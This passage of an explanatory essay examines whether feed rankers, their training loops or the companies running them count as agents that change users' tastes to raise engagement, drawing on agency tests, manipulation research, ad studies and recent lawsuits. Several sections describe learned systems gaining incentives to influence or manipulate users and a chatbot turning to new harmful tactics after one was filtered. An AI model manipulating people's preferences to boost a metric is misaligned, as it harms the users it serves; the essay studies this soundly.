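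All of these experiments also left the rest of the platform unchanged. If a ranker promotes angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and those posts then reach users of the chronological feed too. As Milli and colleagues point out, an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people cannot detect this effect.

Polarization, the outcome researchers have measured most often, is also a poor stand-in for preference shift. A survey of warmth toward the other party measures how people feel about a group, which can change independently of what they want to see. In the X experiment, people's opinions and the accounts they followed changed while polarization did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

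The changes that raise engagement most may have nothing to do with politics. X's ranker increased the share of posts from entertainment accounts by 9.1 percentage points, more than it did for political content. If seven weeks of this feed made people want more entertainment, a survey about political parties would not show it. A more direct test would be to offer everyone the same items before and after the experiment and record what they choose.

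### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether a ranker changes people because the change raises engagement, researchers would have to alter the change's effect on engagement, retrain the ranker, and see whether its recommendations differ.

A platform could start by measuring how much later engagement a change in taste produces. For several months, it would show randomly chosen users more of one kind of content, such as political videos, while a control group saw the usual mix. Both groups would then choose from the same menu of items, all from channels new to everyone, so that neither group would click more because of channels it had already discovered. If the heavily exposed group clicked more, the difference would be an estimate of the effect.

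Engineers would then train two rankers on the same records, with the same planning horizon. They would give the first full credit for later engagement. Whenever the second showed a political video, they would subtract the estimated gain from changed tastes from its credit. After training, they would freeze both rankers and give them identical user histories and candidate items. If a political video beats a gardening video only because of the later clicks it produces, as in the earlier example, the first ranker should place it above the gardening video and the second should place it below.

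Almost any change to the training target will alter some recommendations, so the engineers would also need a third ranker, trained with the same total credit subtracted from randomly chosen videos. They would need to train each version several times, because two training runs can produce different policies even on the same data. If the ranker with full credit consistently showed more political videos than both others, and showed them mainly to people whose tastes those videos change, that would be strong evidence for Russell's claim. If the recommendations hardly differed, people's existing tastes would be the better explanation.

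None of the field studies described here is such an experiment. The YouTube trial by Ie and colleagues resembled one in that it compared rankers with long and short horizons. But a ranker with a long horizon also gets credit when people come back because they were satisfied, so the reported gain in engagement time does not show whether the ranker changed anyone's tastes or chose videos in order to change them.

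Outside researchers could not do this alone. They would need the platform's training records, candidate items and training code, enough computing power to retrain the ranker, and permission to keep groups of users on different feeds for months. A browser extension can rearrange the posts X has already selected, but it cannot retrain X's ranker. Researchers could train their own ranker inside such an extension. This would test whether a ranker can learn to change real people, but not whether X's ranker has done so.

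Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) argued for more limited access in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, a report for the Global Partnership on AI. They wrote that outsiders' methods at the time could not properly test causal claims, and that governments should work with companies to measure users' attitudes toward harmful content in the A/B tests that companies already run. Companies would not have to disclose their code or users' personal data. The New Zealand government had invited one company to take part.

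The later experiments on X show that outsiders can test some causal claims. The proposal would still be valuable, because company tests can include far more people. But comparing existing rankers shows only how each one affects users, not whether training would have produced a different ranker if changing users had not increased engagement.

The platform would also have to apply the altered payoff when it decides which ranker to keep. If engineers removed the reward for changing users' tastes from training but still adopted whichever version won a long A/B test on engagement, they could choose one that happened to shift tastes in a way that raised engagement.

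## The training loop as the optimizer

Between updates, a ranker cannot respond to changes in how people react to it. Suppose a company trains a ranker on return visits, and a kind of video that used to bring viewers back starts to drive them away. The ranker keeps giving those videos high scores until the next training run, which corrects the scores using new records of viewers leaving. One view of recommender systems builds on this contrast and holds that the training loop does the optimizing, while the ranker in use pursues nothing. If so, Russell is right that something adjusts to how users change, but the training loop does the adjusting, not the ranker.

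Ordinary definitions of a recommender, such as the one in *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022), describe the ranker but not the process that produced it.

### The adaptation test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an adaptation test, by which any system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects counts as an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit passes, because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

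The paper's main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy. It reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

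The mouse has only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese if it heads left, so it heads right. Heading left becomes better if an experimenter changes q to 0.1. It also becomes better if q stays the same and p falls to 0.25, because the mouse must then head left in order to slide right. A mouse that learns of either change, for instance through repeated trials, will switch direction. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would get the cheese just as often at first, but it would fail the test because it would not switch.

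If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single trial without warning, even a clever mouse will go the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore change the rules for all trials, so that the mouse can learn about the change, and compare policies after learning has settled.

Further experiments can separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it stands, it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which means it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. In a feed, the goal could be clicks, with the user's tastes as a means to get them. The paper proves that such experiments identify every decision and goal correctly, but only under strong assumptions, mainly that agents always find the best policy and that experimenters can alter each part of the system at will.

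A thermostat alone fails the test, but a thermostat considered together with the process that created it passes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the rewiring would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Most learned policies would differ only if someone retrained them in a different environment, so the training process is an agent, while the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

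### Rewarding predicted clicks

Kenton and colleagues use their method to examine a proposal for a safer recommender. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks it actually gets. If political videos made someone more political, the reward would still reflect the opinions that person started with, so changing them should not increase the reward. In Everitt and colleagues' causal diagram, no path led from the recommendation through the changed opinions to the reward, and they judged the design safe.

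Whether it is safe to reward a recommender for the clicks a model predicts from users' original opinions depends on how the company obtains that model. Companies commonly fit it to past clicks from people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. How people react to influence affects what they click on, and therefore the model's predictions and the reward based on them. If people reacted differently, training would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system can be said to influence users in a goal-directed way, even though its reward does not include their changed opinions.

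In the earlier example, a gardening video has a 0.32 chance of a click, while a political video has a 0.30 chance but also adds 0.10 expected clicks later by changing its viewers. If the company credits each video in its records with the clicks that follow it, a model fitted to those records will predict 0.40 for the political video, even if its only input about each user is their original opinions. The ranker will then choose the political video. If that video had left its viewers unchanged, the model would have predicted 0.30 and the ranker would have chosen the gardening video.

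Crediting each video only with its immediate click would reduce this effect but not eliminate it. If the model's only information about people is the opinions they held when they joined, clicks by people whose opinions have since changed still count as evidence about the original opinions.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that Everitt and colleagues probably had another procedure in mind. (Everitt is an author of both papers, so the criticism is partly a self-correction.) Farquhar and colleagues describe that procedure as learning a model of a person's preferences, freezing the model and using it to supply the reward. They require that the preferences used for scoring not depend on anything the recommender's action affects. A model meets this condition if it is frozen beforehand, but not if the company keeps refitting it to new clicks.

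Freezing the model stops the recommender from raising its own reward by changing people, but it does not remove what the model has already learned. If the frozen model predicts 0.40 for the political video because earlier viewers changed, the ranker will still choose that video. To avoid this, designers would need a model of how people would react if their opinions stayed the same, which ordinary click records do not supply. Updating the model is also risky. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining a model of what someone wants may not undo an earlier influence, because a person who has already changed may ask to stay that way.

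The two versions of the design have the same diagram, so the diagram alone cannot show which one is safe. Kenton and colleagues say this casts doubt on other work that infers incentives from such diagrams, including an early version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper on user tampering. The problem does not affect the simulation in that paper, in which the ranker learned to polarize users regardless of what the diagram implied.

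### Selection among myopic rankers

Companies train many models and choose among them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that this outer loop could favor manipulation even if every model in it is myopic. They write that training, retraining and tuning models on short-term metrics "might exert optimization pressure" toward the long-term strategies that most increase profits. Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of a network. They base this argument on work by Krueger and colleagues, in which myopic learners often acted on a hidden incentive once population-based training selected among them.

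A hypothetical example shows how the outer loop could work. Engineers train two rankers, A and B, to predict only the current click, but with different settings. Ranker B happens to show slightly more episodes of serials, and its users gradually come to enjoy following them.

| Ranker | Clicks per user in week 1 | Clicks per user in week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 49 | 53 |

A does better in a test that measures only the first week, but B does better in one that measures the eighth. Suppose the engineers keep B, try small variations on its settings, and again keep whichever version does best in week 8. Over several rounds, they will tend to move toward rankers that build the habit, even though no model ever received credit for a later click.

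The strength of this pressure depends on how much the candidates differ in their influence on users. Suppose engineers compare ten rankers with an accurate, long test. Some of the variation in engagement comes from how well each ranker matches existing tastes, with standard deviation m, and some comes from how it changes tastes, with standard deviation c. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, keeping the best ranker raises engagement through changed tastes by an average of

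1.54 × c² ÷ √(m² + c²)

The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If m is 0.4 percent of engagement and c is 0.3 percent, one round of selection adds about 0.49 percent through better matching and 0.28 percent through changed tastes. If c is only 0.1 percent, the gain from changed tastes falls to about 0.04 percent. Freitas-Groff's doubt about current feeds amounts to a guess that c is much smaller than m. Selection for influence would then be weak but not absent. Measurement error weakens it further, and a test that ends before tastes have changed cannot select for the change.

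Retraining alone does not select models in this way. A company that refits one myopic model to new clicks never compares it with a rival, so it has no chance to choose the one whose influence is more profitable. Retraining can still amplify an imbalance in the data. As *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* explains, if the data contain too much of one item, training on them leads the algorithm to recommend that item, which adds still more of it to the data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated similar feedback loops with several recommenders and datasets, and the variety of what each person consumed shrank over time in all of them. How often people accepted recommendations mainly affected the level of variety, not its decline. A loop can therefore narrow what people consume without anyone selecting recommenders for that effect.

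Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, propose replacing the older terms with “feedback loops”. They describe the evidence for the older concepts as mixed and note that almost every paper seems to define them differently. The new term avoids some of that confusion, but it covers both amplification and selection. Only selection supports the claim that feeds change people because the change raises engagement.

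Companies may also tune less often than the outer-loop argument suggests. According to *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023), engineers often leave hyperparameters fixed when they retrain a model because tuning is expensive, particularly for models that need frequent updates. The paper also shows why a setting can matter more in later rounds of training than in the first. In its experiments, models were trained repeatedly on film and music data, with the successful recommendations from each round added to the data for the next. The models represented each user and item as a list of numbers, and those with longer lists gathered new data more efficiently. A model with lists of 64 numbers gathered data about only a small proportion of the items. Academic evaluations usually cover only the first round, so they would miss differences that build up over the loop. A company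 that tuned its ranker on first-round results alone could not select for slow effects, good or bad.

Companies sometimes counteract this pressure. Carroll and colleagues note, citing Thorburn and colleagues' explainer among other sources, that platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait explicitly. Their argument shows that a company cannot rule out selection for long-term influence just by making every model myopic. It does not show that such selection has shaped an existing feed, because they do not measure the outer loop's pressure on any real platform.

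### Selecting for an effect and aiming at it

Ranker B only predicts whether a user will click on the current item. It does not try to hook users, even if the company keeps it because it builds a habit. "B shows serials because they bring people back" correctly explains why B is in use, but not how B scores a video. In the 2021 forum exchange, reallyeli was asking for the first kind of explanation.

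Aiming at an effect requires more. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. They also report a definition by their co-author Henry Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. B has alternatives, but it doesn't foresee the habit, because no part of its score predicts it.

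The long-horizon ranker in YouTube's three-week trial is a harder case, because its score for a video includes an estimate of later engagement. That estimate is a single number that does not distinguish viewers who were satisfied from viewers who were changed, so the ranker could predict the engagement without predicting the change in the person. The network might still represent such changes internally, and Carroll and colleagues warn that what such a system has learned about the world is often implicit and hard to inspect.

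Some rankers explicitly estimate their effect on people. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) describes models that Facebook has used in ranking its feed. They estimate which content producers would create the most long-run value for users if the feed showed their posts more. The method works because producers change what they do in response to the distribution they get. The designers intended this influence, which is on producers rather than on readers' tastes. Still, a ranker with such a score chooses posts partly for their expected effect on someone's later behavior, which is closer to aiming than anything B does. But a frozen version would fail the adaptation test, because if producers stopped responding to attention, it would keep promoting them based on old estimates.

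Farquhar and colleagues use a weaker test for intention. They count influence as intentional if a system has an incentive to control something and does influence it. This test doesn't require looking inside the network, but it doesn't distinguish a ranker that predicts its effect on people from one that was merely selected because of that effect.

The difference between selection and aim matters in practice. If moderators remove all serials, a frozen B will not look for another habit-building genre. The outer loop might find one after a few rounds, because any candidate that happened to build a habit would do well in the long test. Training had a similar result in Williams and colleagues' chatbot experiment, where filtering out one harmful tactic led to another. Editing the ranker may therefore help only temporarily if the company keeps choosing its successors by the same metric.

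### A thermostat and its designer

The adaptation test may be too easy to pass if it counts the process that created a system. A thermostat and its engineer, taken together, pass the test, but the engineer was already an agent, so we learn nothing about the thermostat. Similarly, if the training loop includes the people who run it, calling the loop an agent may only restate that people have goals.

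Kenton and colleagues accept the result for the thermostat. They think simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them, and that people looking for goal-directed behavior should often include that process. This is why they draw the boundary so widely, but it doesn't distinguish a training loop from a workshop.

A thermostat factory and an automated training loop respond differently when engineers don't know that conditions have changed and simply follow their usual routine. The factory would go on making the same thermostat after someone reversed the heaters, because it adapts only when a designer notices the change. The training loop would produce a different ranker once users' behavior changed and the new clicks arrived. Staff usually decide whether to launch the new ranker, but it would reflect the change in users even if no one understood what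 had changed.

It also helps to apply the test to one effect at a time. Kenton and colleagues describe adaptation as a test of whether a system's influence on a particular variable is goal-directed or incidental. A thermostat together with its designer passes the test for room temperature, so passing is not alarming in itself. A training loop might pass for clicks but fail for users' tastes, and Russell's argument depends on it passing for tastes. Suppose political videos began to make people less political instead of more, with no effect on immediate clicks. A loop that trained and selected rankers only by immediate clicks on each video would keep producing the same kind of ranker, whereas one that counted later clicks could produce a different kind.

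Drawing the boundary too narrowly can mislead as well. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learner with two parts. The critic is trained to predict accurately the reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Someone who treats only the critic as an agent will miss the incentive to influence the world, because the critic is trained only for accuracy. The incentive becomes visible when both parts are analyzed as one system. A feed ranker has a similar division, with a network that predicts reactions and a sorting step that puts the highest score first. So the fact that the network only makes predictions does not show that the whole system is indifferent to engagement.

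The test's result depends on where the modeler draws the boundary, so a critic could say that modelers can find agents wherever they want. Kenton and colleagues concede that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the variables in the model, and that the level of detail may affect whether the test finds an agent at all. They advise choosing variables that researchers can both measure and change, such as a recommender's selected content and a user's preferences. Once the modeler has fixed the variables, an experiment can still produce a result the modeler did not expect.

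### Rankers that keep learning

The line between a ranker and its training loop is clear only if updates are rare. Facebook retrained its notification policy daily, and a bandit learner can update after every click. Suppose users' reactions to some kind of video reverse on a Monday. A ranker retrained monthly may take weeks to respond, one retrained daily may respond on Tuesday, and one that learns continuously may respond within minutes. The adaptation test does not specify how fast a system must adapt to count as an agent.

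A defender of the test can reply that the ranker and its updating rule form one system when they run together, and that this system passes. The claim that the software in use pursues nothing then no longer holds, because that software includes the part that learns. But constant updating does not lengthen the planning horizon. A ranker that adjusts after every click to make the next click more likely adapts quickly to what people like now, but it may never respond to a change in how its recommendations affect their tastes.

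Even a frozen ranker adapts in a sense, because it responds to a user's recent reactions. Whether this counts as a new policy depends on what counts as a trial. The mouse learns from earlier trials. If each visit to the feed is a trial, earlier visits play the same role for the ranker, and it can pass the test for immediate clicks. If a trial is a whole month of visits, the ranker fails the test because the rule that turns histories into recommendations stays the same throughout.

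The policy that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained shows how far such adaptation can go. It could distinguish partisans from the centrist by their early clicks and treat them differently without further training, because training had already covered both kinds of user. If opposing articles had then begun to win partisans over instead of hardening their views, a frozen copy could have detected the new effect only through click patterns it had learned to interpret under the old one.

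## The company as the optimizer

An automated training loop can fit a ranker to its users without anyone noticing, but people at the company choose the measure of success it optimizes. They also choose which experiments to run and which version to launch. Some critics therefore think that calling the ranker an agent wrongly attributes the company's aim and responsibility to the software. Haugen (2021), in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*, told a US House subcommittee that Facebook programs its algorithms to maximize profits and so decides which speakers people hear.

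### Choosing what to count

YouTube used to recommend videos largely by the number of clicks they received. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), the company announced that time watched would matter more. It compared the old method to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. In September, YouTube (2012) added a commercial reason for the change. The average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do". The company also deliberately lengthened the planning horizon, explaining that it now favored videos that increased viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter".

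YouTube says in a later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, that views immediately dropped by 20 percent and that it kept the change because it wanted to deliver more value to viewers. A company that compared rankers by views would have rejected the new one. The old ranker could not have made this switch itself, because click predictions contain no information about whether clicks are the right thing to count. People saw that videos with misleading thumbnails were ranking well and decided that this was a problem.

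YouTube's staff also overrule the metrics. Some viewers may report that they are very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat, but YouTube doesn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators rate such videos, a model learns to copy their ratings, and the system demotes whatever the model classifies as borderline. After YouTube began doing this in 2019, Americans spent 70 percent less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. Overruling a metric doesn't always reduce total watch time, which rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos.

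Facebook made a similar choice in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced that it would prioritize posts from friends and family and posts likely to start conversations between people. He warned publishers and businesses that they might lose reach and said that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. The company gave up some of the time people spent on Facebook to get more interaction between them. The changes cut time spent by roughly 5 percent, Fortune (2018) reported, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defended them on the grounds that people would interact more over time and that Facebook would be more successful in the long term.

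The new formula's heavy weight on reshares also helped harmful posts spread, which was not what Mosseri had announced. Haugen told British legislators that Facebook "never set out to prioritise polarising and divisive content" and described it as a side effect of the company's choices (Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Her statements to the two legislatures are compatible, because a company can choose a metric deliberately without foreseeing its effects. If it keeps the metric after discovering them, however, it has chosen to accept them.

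Staff may also have had a financial reason to keep the 2018 metric. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary* quotes Haugen as saying that employees would lose bonuses if they hurt the metric. It adds that Zuckerberg has given Congress a different account of how the company rewards its staff. If Haugen is right, the metric influenced which changes employees proposed as well as which posts the ranker showed. The more strictly managers launch whatever raises the metric, the more their decisions resemble an automated selection step.

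### How Google measured a change in its users

The clearest case of a company changing its product because of how the product changes people comes from search advertising. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked at Google, describe how they measured changes in people's willingness to click on its ads. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them ("ads blindness"), while good ads have the opposite effect ("ads sightedness").

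An ordinary A/B test cannot isolate this effect. If one group sees more ads than another, it will click a different number of times simply because its pages are different. The researchers kept two groups on different treatments for months and then gave both the same treatment. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen before. The experiments on X's feed did not include this kind of comparison.

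A second design let the researchers track the change as it happened. They gave one group the new treatment every day. Each day, they also gave it to a new random sample of people who had almost always had the old one. Both groups saw the same kind of page that day, so the difference between them measured the effect of the longer exposure.

Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, with about the same learning rate each time. A curve of that kind has the form

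change after d days = final change × (1 − e^(−αd))

where α is the learning rate. If α were 0.02 per day, a two-week test would capture 24 percent of the final change and a 90-day test 83 percent. A company that ran only short tests would miss most of the effect.

The effect can reverse a decision. Suppose an extra ad raises revenue by 4 percent at first but eventually makes people 6 percent less willing to click. Revenue ends up at 1.04 × 0.94 = 0.978 of its original level, a loss of about 2 percent, even though the extra ad would have looked profitable in a short test. Google found strong long-term effects on smartphones and cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

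Google also built the effect into its software. In 2011, it changed the function that selects and orders search ads so that it accounted for the long-term impact of showing each ad. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), people's later willingness to click depended mainly on the relevance of the ads they had seen and the quality of the pages those ads led to. The new function therefore gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking.

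The debate about feeds often conflates three claims, all of which hold here, at least at the level of the company. The ads changed users, the change affected revenue, and Google altered its system for that reason. Unlike the case Russell describes, this one concerns search ads, and the researchers measured whole populations, not individuals. The ads probably changed people's expectation that an ad would be worth clicking, not their tastes. Google also earned more by giving people better ads, which is hardly manipulation. But the same method works for bad influence as well as good. A company could use it to find out which videos build a habit, then show more of them.

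Feed companies have studied the same kind of change. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments at LinkedIn to learn how different ads in members' feeds affect their behavior over time. They wanted a better way to balance revenue and engagement, which often conflict.

### How much control staff have

A company can choose a metric without controlling all of its effects. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan thinks many of social media's effects arise as the platform's design, its users and the people who make content interact and adapt to one another, and he criticizes blaming either the algorithm or human nature. American politicians, for instance, became less civil online because uncivil posts attracted more attention.

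Creators respond to a metric once they know, or think they know, what it is. After YouTube switched to watch time, some made their videos shorter so that more viewers would reach the end, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither tactic was likely to work. A former social media producer at Fox News admitted to posting divisive material because it attracted comments. A ranker can therefore show more divisive posts because people are writing more of them, even if its policy and its readers' tastes have stayed the same.

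Narayanan concludes that engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. When Facebook cut the weight on reshares in 2020, it kept the weight on comments high. Since divisive posts attract comments too, he suspects the correction may also have backfired, though he says outsiders cannot be sure without more internal documents.

Narayanan thinks platform engineers have left themselves with little control over what their recommender systems promote. They try to treat all permitted content neutrally, and they assume that an algorithm trained on behavior knows better than they do what people want. This lack of control seems to weaken the view that the company is the optimizer, because it is odd to say that a company aims at results it can barely steer. But both the neutrality and the trust in the algorithm are decisions about how to run a platform. A newspaper editor who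 printed whatever sold best would also have little say over what appeared on the front page, though the editor could take that control back.

Facebook sometimes knew the tradeoffs it was making. In early 2021, it surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models to recognize the difference. The first successful model reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker version. The company had two working options and had measured the drawbacks of each, so the outcome cannot be blamed on an algorithm its makers didn't understand. However, this case concerns which posts people saw and does not show that Facebook set out to change anyone's tastes.

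### What the trials decided

Recent American court cases have addressed what the companies knew. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The plaintiff was a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. Meta must pay 70 percent of the $6 million award, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

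Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent about an effect it never wanted. But the jury also found that both companies had acted with malice, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Under California law, malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety as well as intent to injure them. The finding suggests that the jurors thought the companies knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. The jurors split 10 to 2 on questions about negligent design. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

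A federal case brought by a group of states dealt more directly with intention. The states claimed that Meta intentionally designed its products to be addictive, as summarized in Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. At the start of the trial in August, Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry. The company then agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement came before Zuckerberg was due to testify and left the question of intention undecided.

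These cases concern the harm that whole platforms may do to young people, so they don't test whether a ranker changes people's tastes because the change raises engagement. But they show that a jury can hold a company responsible for its product without first deciding whether any part of that product is an agent.

### Whether a company can be an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that companies, and not only the people in them, can literally want and believe things. They count something as an agent if it has goals and beliefs about its surroundings and can act on those beliefs to pursue those goals. A group can meet these conditions if its decision-making procedures make it behave this way as a whole.

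Their main argument is that a group's judgments can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch a new ranker, and the company's rule is to launch only if the ranker raises engagement and is safe for users.

| Manager | Raises engagement? | Safe for users? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of research | Yes | No | No |
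| Head of policy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each manager's views are consistent. Most of the managers think the ranker raises engagement and most think it is safe, yet most oppose the launch. If the company votes on the two conditions and then applies its rule, it will launch a ranker that two of its three managers would have rejected. List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants to remain consistent cannot simply adopt the majority view on every question, and so needs a way to form its own judgments.

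YouTube and Google fit this account well. YouTube wanted to grow, came to believe that clicks were misleading, and changed its metric. Google as a company also passes the adaptation test for users' willingness to click. If people had not learned to ignore poor ads, Google would not have had its main reason for halving the number of ads on phones.

List and Pettit set further conditions for holding a group responsible. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand what is at stake, and control which option it takes. The second condition can be hard to meet in a large company, because the people who know about a problem may not be the ones who decide. Haugen told the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill that when she saw possible national security threats at Facebook, she did not know how to raise them, because she had no faith in her managers. She also said that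 the company promoted people who focused on the goals they were given, and not necessarily those who asked about public safety. A company organized this way may fail to understand what it is doing, but that is a weak excuse, because it can change its own reporting lines and promotion rules.

### When a company means well

Even a company with good aims and good information about its users' behavior can harm them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The host wants to please the guest and assumes from the eating that the guest wants more, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

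In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and the thoughtful self's judgment counts as what the user really wants. After each item, the thoughtful self remains interested with probability q. Until it loses interest, it gets an average value of v from each item, but it always gives up W, the value of doing something else. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item whatever the thoughtful self would prefer. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items consumed and the expected net benefit are

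items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the thoughtful self is still interested. The second covers the time when the user would like to stop but keeps going. The table uses invented values, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4.0 |
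| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0.50 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Extremely tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen visits from 11 items to 14, so a test that measures only visit length cannot distinguish them, even though one leaves users much worse off and the other makes them better off. With the fourth feed, a visit would last 19 items and have a net benefit of −4, so the thoughtful self stays away. If a platform gradually made its original feed more tempting, visits would grow to nearly 15 items before users suddenly quit.

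When YouTube introduced watch time, it wrote that people watching more "signals to us that they're happier". Inferring happiness from watch time is the host's mistake, or at least risks it. YouTube later acknowledged that not all watch time is equal and began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It now counts time as "valued" only if the viewer gives four or five stars, and it trains a model to predict the ratings of people who don't respond. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a related experiment that Meta employees have worked on with outside researchers, in which Facebook's ranking responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. A company that knows about such alternatives can no longer claim that it can measure only engagement.

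The model complicates both Russell's argument and the view that the company is the optimizer. In the model, users' tastes never change, so people can scroll more and regret it without any shift in preferences. The company wants only to make its users happy, so it isn't aiming for a tempting feed. Its choice of metric explains why longer visits count as success, but explaining why the feed fills up with tempting items also requires looking at how training and testing select whatever lengthens visits.

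### Whether the company's agency rules out the software's

Finding an agent at one level does not rule out finding one at another. A company that pays its sales staff on commission has its own aim, but so does a salesperson who discovers that scaring elderly customers brings in more orders, a tactic the manager may know nothing about. Similarly, a company could choose engagement as its metric, and its ranker, or the loop that trains it, could raise engagement in a way nobody at the company had considered. The comparison does not show that rankers do this. Unlike the salesperson, who foresees the effect of a frightening story, a ranker might only have learned that certain items score well.

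As with the thermostat factory, we can ask what would happen if users changed but employees made no new decisions. Google's mobile ad load would have stayed the same, because people chose it after studying experimental results. Facebook's notification policy could have changed within days, because the company retrained it daily on new data. The company did almost all the adapting for Google's ad load, while software did part of it for Facebook's notifications.

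Google's 2011 ad-ranking function falls in between. It scores ads partly by their expected effect on people's later behavior, so the software selects ads partly to change that behavior. But people discovered the effect and decided to include it in the function. The researchers' model of the effect also relied on very few data points, each a study that usually lasted about three months. If people started responding to ads differently, the model's estimates would be out of date until someone ran new studies.

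An employer can be liable for what a salesperson does, and a manufacturer for what a machine does, although only the salesperson is an agent. Meta and YouTube are therefore no less responsible for what their rankers do if the rankers turn out to be agents. If anything, a company that knew its software could find new ways to influence people would have more reason to monitor it.

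## What each test of agency says about a feed ranker

Whoever bears the responsibility, the status of the software itself depends on the kind of ranker as well as on the test. Five systems cover most of the disputed cases:

- a frozen click predictor, which scores each item by the chance of a click now and no longer learns
- the same click predictor, with daily retraining on clicks from its own feed
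- a series of click predictors, from which the company keeps whichever version brings the most people back during a 28-day test
- a frozen policy that came out of reinforcement learning with a long planning horizon
- the same long-horizon policy with continuous updates

The system includes any software that retrains, selects or updates the ranker. The table lists verdicts on whether each system is an agent that changes users' tastes to increase engagement. They are based on the assumptions that feeds can change tastes and that some tastes bring more engagement.

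| System | Design intent | Compression | Adaptation | Mechanism | New plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen click predictor | No | Borderline | No | No | No |
| Click predictor retrained daily | No | Borderline | Probably no | No | No |
| Rankers selected by 28-day return visits | Contested | Yes, over many rounds | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen long-horizon policy | Contested | Yes, if it gives up clicks | No | Unclear | No |
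| Long-horizon policy with continuous updates | Contested | Yes, if it gives up clicks | Yes | Unclear | No |

The compression and adaptation tests are both behavioral. A system passes the compression test if a goal describes its behavior better than a simple rule does. The last column applies AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's criterion, which is whether a system makes plans in new situations.

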